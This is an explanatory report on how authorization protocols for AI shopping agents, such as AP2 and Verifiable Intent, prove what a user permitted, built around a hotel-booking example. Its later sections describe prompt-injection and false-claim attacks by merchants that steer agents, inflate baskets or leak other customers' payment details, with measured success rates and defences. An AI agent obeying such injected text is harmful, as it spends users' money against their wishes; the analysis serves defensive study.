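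The *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)*, another draft in the IETF archive, includes a hash of the original human instruction in its tokens. If Maya had kept the exact text of Monday's request, she could hash it again and show that "quiet" was in the instruction from the start. If nobody had kept the text, the hash would be useless to her. Even with the text, the hash can't show who gave the instruction.

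*Cryptographically Verifiable Intent Chain for AI Agent Content Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording what each agent in a chain produced and how it transformed what it received, separately from who delegated to whom. In principle, such a record could help find the step where "quiet" disappeared.

### Maya cancels on Tuesday

If Maya's agent carries on after she withdraws her permission, Wednesday's booking fails only if someone looks for a cancellation.

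Mastercard's overview of Verifiable Intent gives expiry dates but no procedure for cancelling layer 2, and the checks in *Quantifying Trust* don't include one either. Layer 3's five-minute life doesn't solve this, because the agent signs a new layer 3 for each purchase. The zero-knowledge design has a similar weakness. It accepts a proof if the one-time number is unused and the time is within the allowed window, and an agent that Maya dismissed on Tuesday can still meet both conditions on Wednesday.

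Goswami's tokens are also short-lived, but the agent has to request each new one from a server, which can refuse. The server is supposed to check the agent's registration, its hash and, where relevant, the workflow, so Maya's change of mind would have an effect only if someone also changed the server's records. A draft on transaction tokens in the IETF archive adds a status list for revoked tokens.

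Under Agent Authenticator, each service stores the agent's key as a separate credential in the user's account and first checks whether that credential has been revoked. Maya could presumably remove the credential from her account, but she might have to do so at all three hotels. An employer could cancel once, through the company's login system, and the authenticator would then destroy the keys.

In Racioppi, the principal signs the revocation, and the proxy must refuse all requests when its information about revocations is too old. If the proxy last updated that information at time u and the maximum age is b, it refuses everything after u + b. If Maya's revocation appears at a later time r, the old mandate can remain usable only until u + b, which is earlier than r + b. With b set to one hour, her cancellation takes effect within an hour even if the proxy loses its connection to the revocation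 service. However, a long outage would also block bookings she still wants.

In Provable Authority, a cancellation creates a new entry in the record, and Wednesday's lookup finds it. Blackburn and colleagues allow a stored copy of the status for low-risk payments and require a live check for high-risk ones. A stored copy from Monday would not show Tuesday's cancellation, so its maximum age matters here too.

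A signed and dated revocation would help Maya even if the booking went through. She could use it to prove that her permission had ended before Wednesday, and the dispute would then be about who should have known it had ended.

### The assistant hands the task to a specialist

If Maya's assistant passes the task to a specialist travel agent, the specialist can't sign for the booking under Verifiable Intent, because layer 2 names only the assistant's key. The specialist can't sign under AP2 either.

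Other designs let the first agent issue a smaller mandate to the second. Madhira (2026), in *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems*, sets out the usual rule that authority may stay the same or narrow at each step but never widen. If Maya allowed 300 euros, three hotels and a deadline of Friday, her assistant could give the specialist 250 euros, two of those hotels and a deadline of Thursday. A mandate for 350 euros or a fourth hotel would fail.

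Mandato applies the same rule to human approval, so a booking that needed Maya's confirmation still needs it after the assistant passes the task on. Agent Authenticator requires the second agent's keys to meet the minimum protection set in Maya's mandate. Under ACAP, a new credential cannot outlast the one it came from, and a counter records how many times agents have passed the task on.

The narrowing rule doesn't limit the total across mandates. The assistant could give two specialists 250 euros each, and both mandates would be narrower than Maya's even though together they allow 500. Racioppi lists how spending quotas interact with delegation as an open design question. A shared reservation like ChainIT's would catch the second booking if both specialists drew on the same budget.

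Cancellation also has to apply to the specialist. Madhira argues that revoking a credential must invalidate everything derived from it. Mandato's proxy verifies the whole chain of mandates for each request, so cancelling Maya's original mandate should stop the specialist. A hotel that checked only the specialist's own credential would miss the cancellation.

Even a perfect delegation chain provides less evidence of Maya's intent with each step. It can prove that she allowed her assistant to delegate and that the specialist stayed within her limits, but she may never have heard of the specialist.

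### How far along these designs are

Most of these designs exist only as papers, drafts or sample code:

| Design | Who signs or proves | What the record covers | Who checks | Does Tuesday's cancellation take effect? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | Credential provider, Maya's device and agent | Card, limits, agent's key and exact purchase | Merchant and card network | The overview gives only expiry dates | Draft with sample code; Mastercard planned to add it to its Agent Pay service |
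| Ganesan's Agent Authenticator | Maya's passkey and the authenticator | Mandate, exact action and any human approval | The service the agent uses | Yes, once someone revokes the agent's key | On paper |
| Racioppi's Mandato | Principal | Tools, inputs, conditions and dates | Proxy | Yes, within the maximum age of its information | Under construction |
| Provable Authority, from Blackburn and colleagues | Principal grants authority; ChainIT signs credentials | Current authority, budget and exact payment | ChainIT's software and the payment platform | Yes, if the status is recent enough | Company architecture |
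| Zero-knowledge design by Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández | Agent | Agent's identity, request and policy | Gateway in front of a service | No | Research prototype |
| Goswami's intent token | Authorization server | Agent's setup, permissions and workflow | The service the agent uses | Only if the server's records change | Individual draft |

IETF working groups have adopted some related drafts. One lets a company's login system decide which applications an agent may reach, and Ganesan reports that providers of such systems already use it for agents. But the draft relies on the user's login session and provides no evidence about the agent's key or the environment where the agent runs.

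For consumer payments, the main standards work is at the FIDO Alliance. Its payments group took over AP2 and Verifiable Intent, which Google and Mastercard contributed. The alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes these contributions as a foundation for the group to evaluate and develop, so their details may still change. In April 2026, the alliance also set up a group on agentic authentication, which is working on how agents prove who they are and for whom they act.

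In Kaushik's account, AP2 defines and communicates consent, and Verifiable Intent provides the evidence for it. The two overlap a good deal, since both contain signed limits, an agent's key and a hash of the final offer. Kaushik worries more that competing protocols will represent the same limits differently. Madhira finds this problem in existing authorization systems, where two services can follow the same standard and still interpret a permission differently. For example, one bank might count Lisbon's tourist tax towards Maya's 300-euro limit and another might leave it out, even though her signature would be valid at both.

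## Do the signed limits say what the person wanted?

Under AP2, the shopping agent writes the limits. The agent's model has to pick out the parts of Maya's request that matter and find a field for each. AP2 leaves this step to whoever builds the agent. Its specification describes the finished constraints as a way to verify that a purchase matches the user's intent, but that works only if the model chose the right constraints.

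Other designs have the same step. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposals for letting users control what agents do. In six, the user writes rules in ordinary language. Five others predict the rules from the user's request and its context instead of asking for them. Some of these proposals then enforce the rules with strict, predictable checks, but these checks will also enforce a rule that is wrong.

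*Banking Done Right* (2025) describes a banking assistant in which a model extracts the details of a transfer from a chat message or a screenshot. Software then checks the details against banking rules, such as whether the amount is more than zero and whether the bank exists. The customer also sees a structured preview. The rule checks would reject a transfer of zero but would not catch a valid transfer to the wrong person.

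### What the signature covers

Maya's limits are an imperfect translation of what she wanted. They permit some purchases she wouldn't be content with, such as the room above the nightclub, and rule out some she would, such as a silent guesthouse at 240 euros that isn't on her list of sellers. When the limits rule out a place like the guesthouse, she misses out on a good room, but this rarely leads to a dispute because no money moves.

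A valid signature is good evidence that she approved the text that defines P, but it is no evidence that P matches W, because the signature check does not use W.

*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) gives the example of a family holiday with a budget of 5,000 dollars. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment is within the budget, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. Wagman, who founded an AI company, wants mandates to include the user's priorities and the trade-offs the user would reject. That would help with some of the failures below, but a few would still occur with a much richer format.

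### Wishes that have no field

"Quiet" is hard to enforce partly because booking software may have no direct measure of noise. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents on 179 real New York hotels, gives each hotel ten attributes, including its price, neighbourhood, star rating and review score. None of them measures noise, though a list of amenities might mention soundproofing. Maya's agent could still look for complaints about noise in the reviews.

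Some wishes don't exist yet when the user signs. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark that includes travel booking, simulates users who notice some of their preferences only when the agent shows them relevant options, so direct questions cannot bring those preferences out. Maya might discover that she minds a shared bathroom when she sees a listing with one. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested shopping agents with users whose preferences developed during the conversation. All the models scored highly when they received complete preferences at the start, but none scored as high when they had to learn them through conversation. The problem is worse for an absent buyer, because she signs before the options appear.

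### Things left unsaid

Free cancellation, unlike noise, is easy to express. It is one of PriceBench's ten attributes, so a developer could write a constraint for it. Maya never mentioned it because she assumed that a sensible person would not tie up 280 euros without asking.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice such gaps. The researchers took 48 computer tasks and wrote seven versions of each: one complete, and six in which the goal, the context or the restrictions were ambiguous or missing. They tested five models with four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with tools and context, in 20,160 runs. They scored every run against the complete version, including restrictions the agent had not been given.

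| What the agent received | Finished the task | Obeyed the restrictions | Did both | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | Not given |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Restrictions ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0% | 4.9% |

An agent that lacks a goal tends to get stuck, which gives it a reason to ask, but one that lacks only a restriction can finish the task without asking. Maya's agent had everything it needed to book a room, so nothing prompted it to ask about the refund.

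The zero in the last row overstates the danger for hotel bookings, because the researchers gave the agents access to forbidden tools, including some that exposed passwords. But they also estimated how often the agents would have succeeded if every agent that asked had received full instructions. Success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the restrictions were missing, because the agents seldom asked.

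Models differ a lot in how often they question the user. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each ran 100 sessions of incomplete office tasks with a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. All three have since been superseded, but Huang and colleagues found that newer models also asked few questions about restrictions.

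### Ambiguous words and changed plans

"Under 150 euros a night" has at least two readings. If one night costs 170 euros and the other 120, the average is 145 and the total is 290, so the booking passes Maya's limit of 300. If she meant that no single night should cost more than 150, the same booking breaks her instruction. The agent had to choose a reading to fill in the field, and the mandate contains only the resulting limit.

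Ambiguity can grow when agents pass a task along. *Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems*, a Huawei internet draft by Jiang, Li and colleagues, describes how successive agents can reinterpret an unclear instruction until the final action no longer matches the original request, even though every message arrives intact. Maya's assistant might turn "quiet" into "residential area", and a specialist agent might then book a room over a neighbourhood bar.

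Limits can also be right when they are signed but out of date by the time the agent acts. Suppose Maya's airline moves her flight by a day. Her mandate is still valid, so the agent books the original nights. Even a perfect translation of her request into limits would not prevent this, because the request itself is out of date. An agent that knows about a change may still not update everything the change affects. *Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an agent changes a train ticket but leaves in place a 2 p.m. reservation that the traveller can no longer make. After three more corrections from the user, the timing was still inconsistent.

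### What fills the space inside the limits

Three hotels may offer dozens of rooms below 300 euros. The limits are indifferent between them, so the agent's own habits decide.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) measured such habits in a mock online shop. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, and the agent had to pick one for a typical buyer. The researchers created 500 pages for each of eight product types, randomising the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it.

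The researchers fitted a model in which each product gets a score and a higher score means a higher chance of selection. For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row adds 1.224 to the score, and price subtracts 1.623 × ln(price). The price factor m that cancels out the better position therefore satisfies

1.623 × ln(m) = 1.224, so m ≈ 2.1.

If the same weights held for hotel rooms, a 280-euro room in the top row would do as well as an identical room at about 130 euros in the bottom row. Both are within Maya's limit, and her signature would be equally valid for either.

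Telling the agents to ignore position barely helped, and position still affected their choices when they received a plain text list instead of a page. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top, so the same mandate could produce a different purchase after an update that Maya never heard about. However, the newest models in the study almost always obeyed an explicit budget, colour or brand, which is a good argument for stating more limits, at least for wishes that can be entered in a field.

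Timing can matter even more than position. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which buyers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants and contractors. When three identical businesses made offers, the buyers' agents took the first offer to arrive 60% to 100% of the time and almost never took the third. The stronger models showed little preference for businesses listed first in the search results, which suggests that position effects depend on the setting. When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, the benefit to consumers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

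The wording of a listing can also affect which product an agent chooses. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed agents two matched products and raised the price of one until the agents chose it only half the time. One product's listing said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it, and the other's said that 1 out of 10 returns it. The two statements are equivalent, but the first supported one of the largest price premiums in the study. Two hotel listings could differ in this way by accident, though deliberate use by a seller is a separate problem.

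Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025 in artificial shops, and newer agents may choose better. The experiments still show why authorizing a purchase is weak evidence of wanting it when the limits are loose. The limits Maya signed allowed many possible purchases, and the agent may have picked the one she got because it was first in a list.

### What an approval shows about the person

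Maya did see the limits on a trusted surface and confirm them with her fingerprint. In the 1941 article *Consideration and Form*, the American legal scholar Lon Fuller gave legal formalities three functions that help in judging what her confirmation is worth. Two are the cautionary and channelling functions already described for signatures. The third is to provide evidence of an agreement's existence and terms.

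AP2's screen provides good evidence of the text a person approved. It can make people think before approving only if they read that text, and recent experiments suggest they often don't.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, with no attacker involved. One group approved every action individually. For a second group, a model decided which actions needed approval. A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

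When the agent requested permission for something outside the task, the three groups agreed 40%, 46% and 67% of the time. Between a third and three fifths of participants accepted a $12 travel insurance policy that nobody had asked for. Some may have decided that insurance was a good idea, and none of them was spending real money, so an approval was not necessarily careless. But the record of an approval would look the same whether or not the person had thought about it. All three groups also reported feeling highly in control.

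Yan's third group also bears on Maya's case, because an open mandate is essentially an "allow" rule that the user sets in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "allow" for only ten. They usually preferred to decide when the case arose, which a buyer who goes offline cannot do.

Outside the laboratory, people often stop reading approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with users' files. Human review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue, which a system that learns from past approvals could mistake for trust.

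The channelling function, which marks an act as legally binding, may be the weakest here. At a checkout, a person sees a price and a button labelled "Buy". On Monday, Maya sees a form with a maximum amount and some hotel names, which looks much like a search filter. A button labelled "Let my agent spend up to 300 euros, including on rooms I can't cancel" would mark the commitment better and make it clear that she might not get a refund.

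### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to show the user's original words beside the limits. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four approval screens with 80 volunteers. When the screen gave a short description of the action, people approved 55% of the requests that broke the user's instructions. When it also showed the exact details, the original instruction and a log of earlier steps, the approval rate fell to 32.5%. Another screen arranged the same facts around the consequence of the action, and the rate was 24.2%, although the difference between these last two screens could be chance.

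The better screens raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 39 for the log and 33 for the rearranged version, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 92% to between 86% and 88%. Half the requests in the study broke the rules because an attacker had interfered, so people at home would probably be less alert than the participants. Still, keeping the original words takes little effort, and a gap between "quiet" and a list of hotel names is easy to spot when the two are side by side.

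When the limits are read back to the user, ordinary code should generate the summary from the signed fields. If a model writes it, the summary may include "a quiet room in Lisbon" although the mandate contains no such limit. It would also help to list what the fields leave out, with a line such as "Your agent will look for a quiet room, but nobody will check this". However, a model still has to identify the omissions, and people will learn to skip a long list.

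Asking the person again makes sense for wishes that no field can express. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, requires approval for every purchase, which Wagman calls a faster checkout button. A price threshold would reduce the interruptions but wouldn't catch the nightclub problem, since the noisy room costs no more than a quiet one. It makes more sense to ask when the expected loss from a misreading outweighs the trouble of asking. If there is a 10% chance that Maya would reject the room, the expected loss on a nonrefundable 280-euro booking is 28 euros. If she can cancel for free, the expected loss is close to zero while the cancellation period lasts. Wagman's suggested rule that the agent should book nothing nonrefundable without asking fits this reasoning.

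*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) proposes a different trigger. A second model reads only the shopper's main concern and the product information, and judges whether the information gives positive evidence that the product resolves the concern. If it doesn't, the agent may at most ask for confirmation. The agent would have to check with Maya before booking a hotel whose page never mentions noise, but it might not have to if the page calls every room "peaceful".

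Asking more questions also has drawbacks. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, found that adding a separate phase for questions made agents succeed more often but also ask more unnecessary questions. And if Maya is on a plane and can't answer, the agent has to either wait and perhaps lose the room, or book without her answer.

Narrower and shorter mandates make P smaller. A list of particular rooms would leave little to the agent's habits, and a mandate that expired that evening would leave less time for her flight to change. But the rooms may sell out, and a mandate that lasts a few hours is of little use to someone who will be away for days. Narrow limits can also require more mandates. *ActWithin* (2026), a paper on delegated payments, notes that AP2's item constraint does not by itself split one open mandate across several checkouts. If Maya wanted one night in each of two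 hotels, she would probably have to approve two mandates, and she gives each extra screen a little less attention.

### Human agents misread instructions too

However, people have always relied on agents who misunderstand them. In *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), a merchant in Liverpool ordered 500 tons of sugar by letter from a firm in Mauritius. The firm shipped about 400 tons, and the merchant refused it. The House of Lords found the order ambiguous and held that the merchant had to accept the shipment because the firm had acted in good faith on a reasonable reading. Nobody concluded that written instructions were worthless as evidence. The law doesn't assume that agents understand perfectly, though how it treats a machine's mistake is a later question.

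The experiments don't show that software misreads people more often than a travel agent would. Allouah and colleagues had no human comparison group, and they point out that human shoppers also favour products at the top of a page. But a good travel agent would probably have asked Maya about cancellation. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) says that human assistants naturally notice missing information and ask about it, while language-model agents are still poor at this.

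A model's mistake can also affect more people than a travel agent's. A travel agent who thinks "quiet" means "outside the centre" misleads that agency's customers, who can learn to be more specific. If a widely used model makes the same mistake, it will write the same faulty limits for everyone who asks for a quiet room, and they will all have signed those limits.

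## What do the signatures still prove when someone manipulates the agent?

A hotel can influence what Maya's agent buys without stealing any key, because the agent has to read the hotel's page. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, the protocol's list of threats and countermeasures, assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible", so the protocol treats every agent as a possible attacker. Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation for its browser, explains that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model itself because a model's behaviour is probabilistic.

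AP2 therefore relies on the signed limits to contain the damage. Even if a web page steers the agent to a bad product, the worst financial and logical effects are "strictly bounded", according to AP2.

Someone with complete control of Maya's agent could spend at most 300 euros at one of three hotels before Friday midnight, assuming that somebody enforces the rule against using her mandates twice. She might lose all of it, because her mandates don't fix the dates of her stay and a booking for the wrong month would still satisfy them.

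A less obvious manipulation would cost her less. Suppose Casa Verde has two suitable rooms, at 110 and 145 euros a night, and her agent would normally book the cheaper one for 220 euros in total. That is 80 euros below her ceiling, so any manipulation that adds no more than 80 euros to the bill will pass the price check.

Even this bound holds only if the limits really came from Maya, and if whoever built her agent filled them in.

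### Limits that the attacker helped to write

Aviv and colleagues showed how the limits themselves can be wrong. In one demonstration, a user asks for one camera for no more than $50 and will be absent when the agent buys it. While drafting the limits, the agent receives misleading information from a merchant, and its draft allows $80 and any seller. A component meant to catch the difference misses it because a software update made its instructions more lenient. The trusted surface displays the higher limit as ordinary headroom for the checkout, the user approves it, and the agent later buys the camera for $80.

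Every signature in this case is valid, and the purchase is within the signed limits. Those limits capped the loss, but the merchant had helped to set them. If the user complained, the merchant could point to an approval of $80 on a screen where everything was visible, and only the original request would show the $50.

This complicates the earlier idea that Maya's agent could search on Monday and list specific rooms in her mandate. Searching first makes the limits narrower but also exposes the agent to hotels' text before it drafts those limits. An agent that takes the price ceiling from Maya's words before opening any hotel page avoids some of that risk. Aviv and colleagues recommend using ordinary code to ensure that merchants' content can supply a price but never justify a higher ceiling or a missing restriction. They also recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum and state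 plainly when any seller is allowed.

The camera example is one of five demonstrations that together cover all eight threats the researchers rated as high-risk, from a catalogue of 48. In another, a payment service that hosts several merchants gives one merchant a payment token belonging to a rival's customer. In a third, an agent falls back to the first version of AP2 and loses the protections added in the second. A fraudster's agent can also supply false risk information so that the payment companies skip the extra check that would have stopped a stolen card.

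"High-risk" has a particular meaning here. The researchers averaged a conventional severity score with a score for features specific to agents, such as autonomy and memory, and multiplied the result by 0.97 because the attacks were demonstrations. Poisoning the information from which an agent drafts a mandate scored

0.97 × (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 ≈ 7.2,

which is just above the threshold of 7.0. Reusing a mandate in a simple deployment had a higher conventional score, 8.9, but only 4.0 for the agent-specific features, so it came out at 6.3. Under this formula, even a threat with the maximum conventional score of 10 needs at least 4.5 agent-specific points to count as high-risk. Theft of a signing key is in the catalogue but not among the eight, and it would be a mistake to conclude that it matters less.

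Eight outside raters applied the same method to 25 of the threats and reached the same severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. This agreement is good evidence that others can apply the scoring consistently. The demonstrations ran on the researchers' own test system. They show that each attack is possible but don't measure how often it would succeed.

### How often manipulation works

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) report an early test in *Whispers of Wealth*. They built a shopping system on the first version of AP2 using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave it a single request for outdoor basketball shoes, and ran ten trials under each of three conditions. Without an attack, the agent ranked the products sensibly. When one product's description contained hidden instructions, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. When a malicious user tried to obtain other customers' data, the system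 exposed it in two of ten trials.

Ten trials are too few for a reliable rate, since two successes are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 51%. Debi and colleagues also tested only one model and no defences, and their system assumed a buyer was present to approve the basket. The study does show that someone can corrupt the agent's decision before there is anything to sign.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a much larger test on the sample code for version 0.2. The user in their scenarios is honest, and the attacker is a merchant who controls the text of a product listing. They measured three kinds of attack:

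| What the merchant's text corrupts | Google model | Scenarios | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lookup of payment details, so that the agent fetches another customer's | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% |
| The basket, so that its items, prices or payee differ from what the merchant displayed | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% |
| The choice, so that the agent prefers a more expensive product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% |

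The first two rates reflect a persistent attacker. The researchers rewrote the attack texts over three rounds, and success rose from 32% to 60% to 90% for the lookup and from 14% to 34% to 56% for the basket. The rate for the corrupted choice comes from a newer model, but on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite it was only 23.3%. The table therefore can't show which kind of attack is most effective in general.

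Attacks on the lookup and the basket use instructions hidden in the listing, and developers can train a model to ignore instructions from such places. The attack on the choice replaces the instruction with a false claim, for instance about what is in stock, and the agent draws a sensible conclusion from that claim.

### Attacks that leave a trace and a lie that leaves none

The Casa Verde booking shows why this matters for evidence. In one version, the hotel's page offers a room at 110 euros, but hidden instructions get the agent to accept a basket that charges 145 for the same room. In the other, the page lists both rooms at their real prices but falsely marks the cheaper one as unavailable, so the agent books the more expensive one.

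| Record | Altered basket | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Prices on the hotel's page | Room A at 110 euros | Room A at 110 euros, room B at 145 euros |
| Hotel's signed offer | Room A at 145 euros | Room B at 145 euros |
| Total against Maya's ceiling | 290 of 300 euros | 290 of 300 euros |
| Signatures and hashes | Valid | Valid |
| Comparison of page and offer | Price differs by 35 euros a night | Everything agrees |

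A program can catch the altered basket by comparing two numbers, but only if someone kept a copy of the prices on the page. AP2's mandates don't include that copy, because they start with the signed offer.

The false claim creates no mismatch in the records. Maya's agent did book room B, its price was 145 euros, and she had permitted a payment of that size. The lie was about room A, which does not appear in the mandates, the offer or the receipts. If room A had been full, these records would be the same and room B might have been the right choice. A check of these records that rejected this booking would therefore reject honest ones too.

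To expose the lie, Maya would need the text that her agent read and the hotel's record of which rooms were free on Wednesday. If a receptionist told the same lie to a human caller, the caller would remember it and could testify, but no person on Maya's side saw or heard this one.

### What the signed limits catch

AP2 can limit the harm only if a mandate contains constraints. Its code release has two sample shopping agents. Louck and colleagues attacked the one for buyers who are present, which leaves the constraints out. The one for absent buyers sets a list of allowed payees and a range for the amount, so the researchers also applied those two constraints to the results of successful attacks on 27 models from several companies.

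The list of payees stopped all 634 attempts to redirect a payment. A ceiling equal to the requested price stopped all 534 inflated prices, where the merchant had displayed $349 and charged $401.35. But the ceiling accepted all 597 baskets with an unrequested extra, because the total hadn't changed. In the remaining 567 cases, the merchant had steered the agent to a more expensive product, and a tight ceiling stopped all of them while a loose one didn't.

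These results support AP2's approach quite well for theft and overcharging. They are less reassuring for Maya, who didn't know the price on Monday and so couldn't set her ceiling equal to it. Her ceiling is 80 euros above the price of the cheaper room, so a lie that costs her 70 euros stays within it. The researchers applied the constraints to recorded results, so there is still no live test of how AP2's agent for absent buyers responds to false claims.

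### Seventeen Google models and one that resisted

False claims worked on all seventeen Google model versions in the study, from small downloadable models to the most capable Pro tier, with success rates between 23.3% and 73.3%. Greater capability did not protect them. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the claim in 61.9% of its completed replies, and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 67.1%. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 41.1%.

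The problem also occurs outside AP2. In tests of two unrelated agent systems, the false claim led the agent to choose the more expensive product in 30 of 30 trials on one and 29 of 30 on the other. Without the claim, neither system chose it in any of 30 trials.

A false claim misled Google's own consumer assistant when the assistant fetched it from a web page, but not when the researchers pasted it into the chat. The assistant recommended the more expensive product in all twelve web page trials and the cheaper one in all eight chat trials. Three other versions of the claim succeeded in seven to twelve of twelve trials, and a page without any claim never changed the recommendation. The samples are small, but the difference is large, and shopping agents get their information mostly from pages they fetch.

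Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 followed the false claim in 1.2% of its completed replies. It declined to recommend the unfamiliar premium brand, tried to check availability with the merchant, or suggested another product. This shows that a commercially available model can treat a merchant's claim as something to verify, so using a language model doesn't make this weakness inevitable.

Opus 5's resistance doesn't show that Anthropic's models are safe in general. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on false premises in 28.1% of 32 scenarios, the same rate as GPT-5.5, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did so in 3.1%. The result also doesn't show how Opus 5 would cope with an attacker who studied it, since the researchers had refined their texts against AP2's undefended sample agent. The cause of the resistance is unknown too, so other developers would find it hard to copy.

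An agent's resistance to manipulation is also hard to use as evidence. AP2's mandates identify the agent's key but not the model behind it, so a hotel or a bank can't tell from them whether the buyer's agent usually checks such claims. Even if it could, a low average rate of manipulation wouldn't prove that the agent wasn't manipulated on Wednesday.

### What A-VIP blocks and what it hands back

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection). It mostly ignores the merchant's wording and checks whether each step towards payment stays within what the user authorized.

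A-VIP protects payment details by preventing the agent from choosing whose details to request. The agent sends only a session identifier. The credential provider identifies the customer from the login and returns a token that works once, for one basket and one merchant. A manipulated agent can't ask for another customer's card because the request has no field for a customer's name. The A-VIP paper reports that a model checker, a program that goes through every possible state of a system, found no way for the details to leak in a small version of the design.

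To protect the basket, A-VIP saves the products and prices when the merchant displays them. It accepts the signed basket only if four conditions hold:

- Each item matches a saved product and price.
- The quantity is no higher than the user's request allows.
- The currency is one that the merchant displayed.
- The total equals the sum of the items.

It also checks that the payment goes to the merchant that displayed the product. Together with checks on reuse and expiry, these rules caught all seven types of altered basket in the study. They would catch the 145-euro charge for the 110-euro room. The study reports no false alarms from these rules, which is plausible because the rules compare exact values and don't interpret text.

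The same rules correctly accepted all 68 baskets that resulted from a false claim, because nothing in those baskets was inconsistent. A-VIP can only refer such a purchase back to the user for confirmation, which it does when the chosen product costs more than the cheapest one that meets the request. This check flagged all 68 purchases. It would miss a false claim that moved the agent to a different product at the same price, or to a cheap one that was worse.

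The researchers also tried 24 honest requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice. A-VIP interrupted all 16 requests that stated no budget. It didn't interrupt the other eight, because it treats a stated budget as permission to spend that much.

That exemption is a serious weakness in Maya's case. She set a budget, so a rule that treats it as permission would allow the 145-euro room without her confirmation. Louck and colleagues say that a budget removes the interruptions without weakening the protection, but this is true only if the budget is too small for the more expensive product. They also say that purchases under a generous budget go to the confirmation rule, but then the rule has to require confirmation for spending within the budget, and the interruptions return. In either case, Maya is offline and can't answer.

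A rule that works without her might copy what Opus 5 did. Before accepting a more expensive room, ordinary code could ask the hotel for a signed offer on the cheapest room that meets her limits. The hotel would have to sell that room or refuse, and a recorded refusal could later be compared with its bookings. This wouldn't stop a hotel determined to lie, but it would leave a record that doesn't exist now.

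A-VIP's full set of checks takes about 20 milliseconds for a typical transaction and doesn't call a language model. The system would be harder to introduce than to run, because protecting the payment lookup requires changes by both credential providers and payment processors. Merchants remain exposed until they switch. A-VIP also has a scanner that looks for suspicious text, which it sensibly uses as a secondary layer. The scanner wrongly blocked 6 of 50 deliberately difficult honest texts, and when other language models rewrote the attacks to avoid it, 79% of those aimed at the basket got past.

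### Using a valid mandate again

Some attacks reuse a permission the agent already has, without changing the agent's decision. Reuse can also happen by accident. If the connection drops after Maya's agent sends its request to Casa Verde, the agent may send it again, and a hotel that checks only the signature and the expiry date could charge her twice.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, studied this problem at eBay before version 0.2 came out. They put a verifier between agents and merchants that performs two checks. One ties the mandate to its setting. When someone signs the mandate, it includes the hash

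h = SHA256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope),

where SHA256 is a widely used hash function and ‖ means that the software joins the pieces of text together. The verifier computes the hash again from the request that it actually receives. If someone has redirected Casa Verde's mandate to Casa Azul, the merchant is different, so the hash is too and the verifier rejects the request.

The other check makes the mandate usable only once. Each mandate contains a one-time number, which the verifier looks up and marks as used in a single indivisible operation, so if two copies arrive at the same moment, only one can succeed.

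In simulations, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of the attacks, while one that also checked the one-time number and the hash stopped all of them. Both were needed, because the one-time number didn't stop redirected mandates and the hash didn't stop repeats in the same setting. The speed, about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 transactions a second, is a more useful result than the perfect score, which is unsurprising for a program that rejects every number it has seen before.

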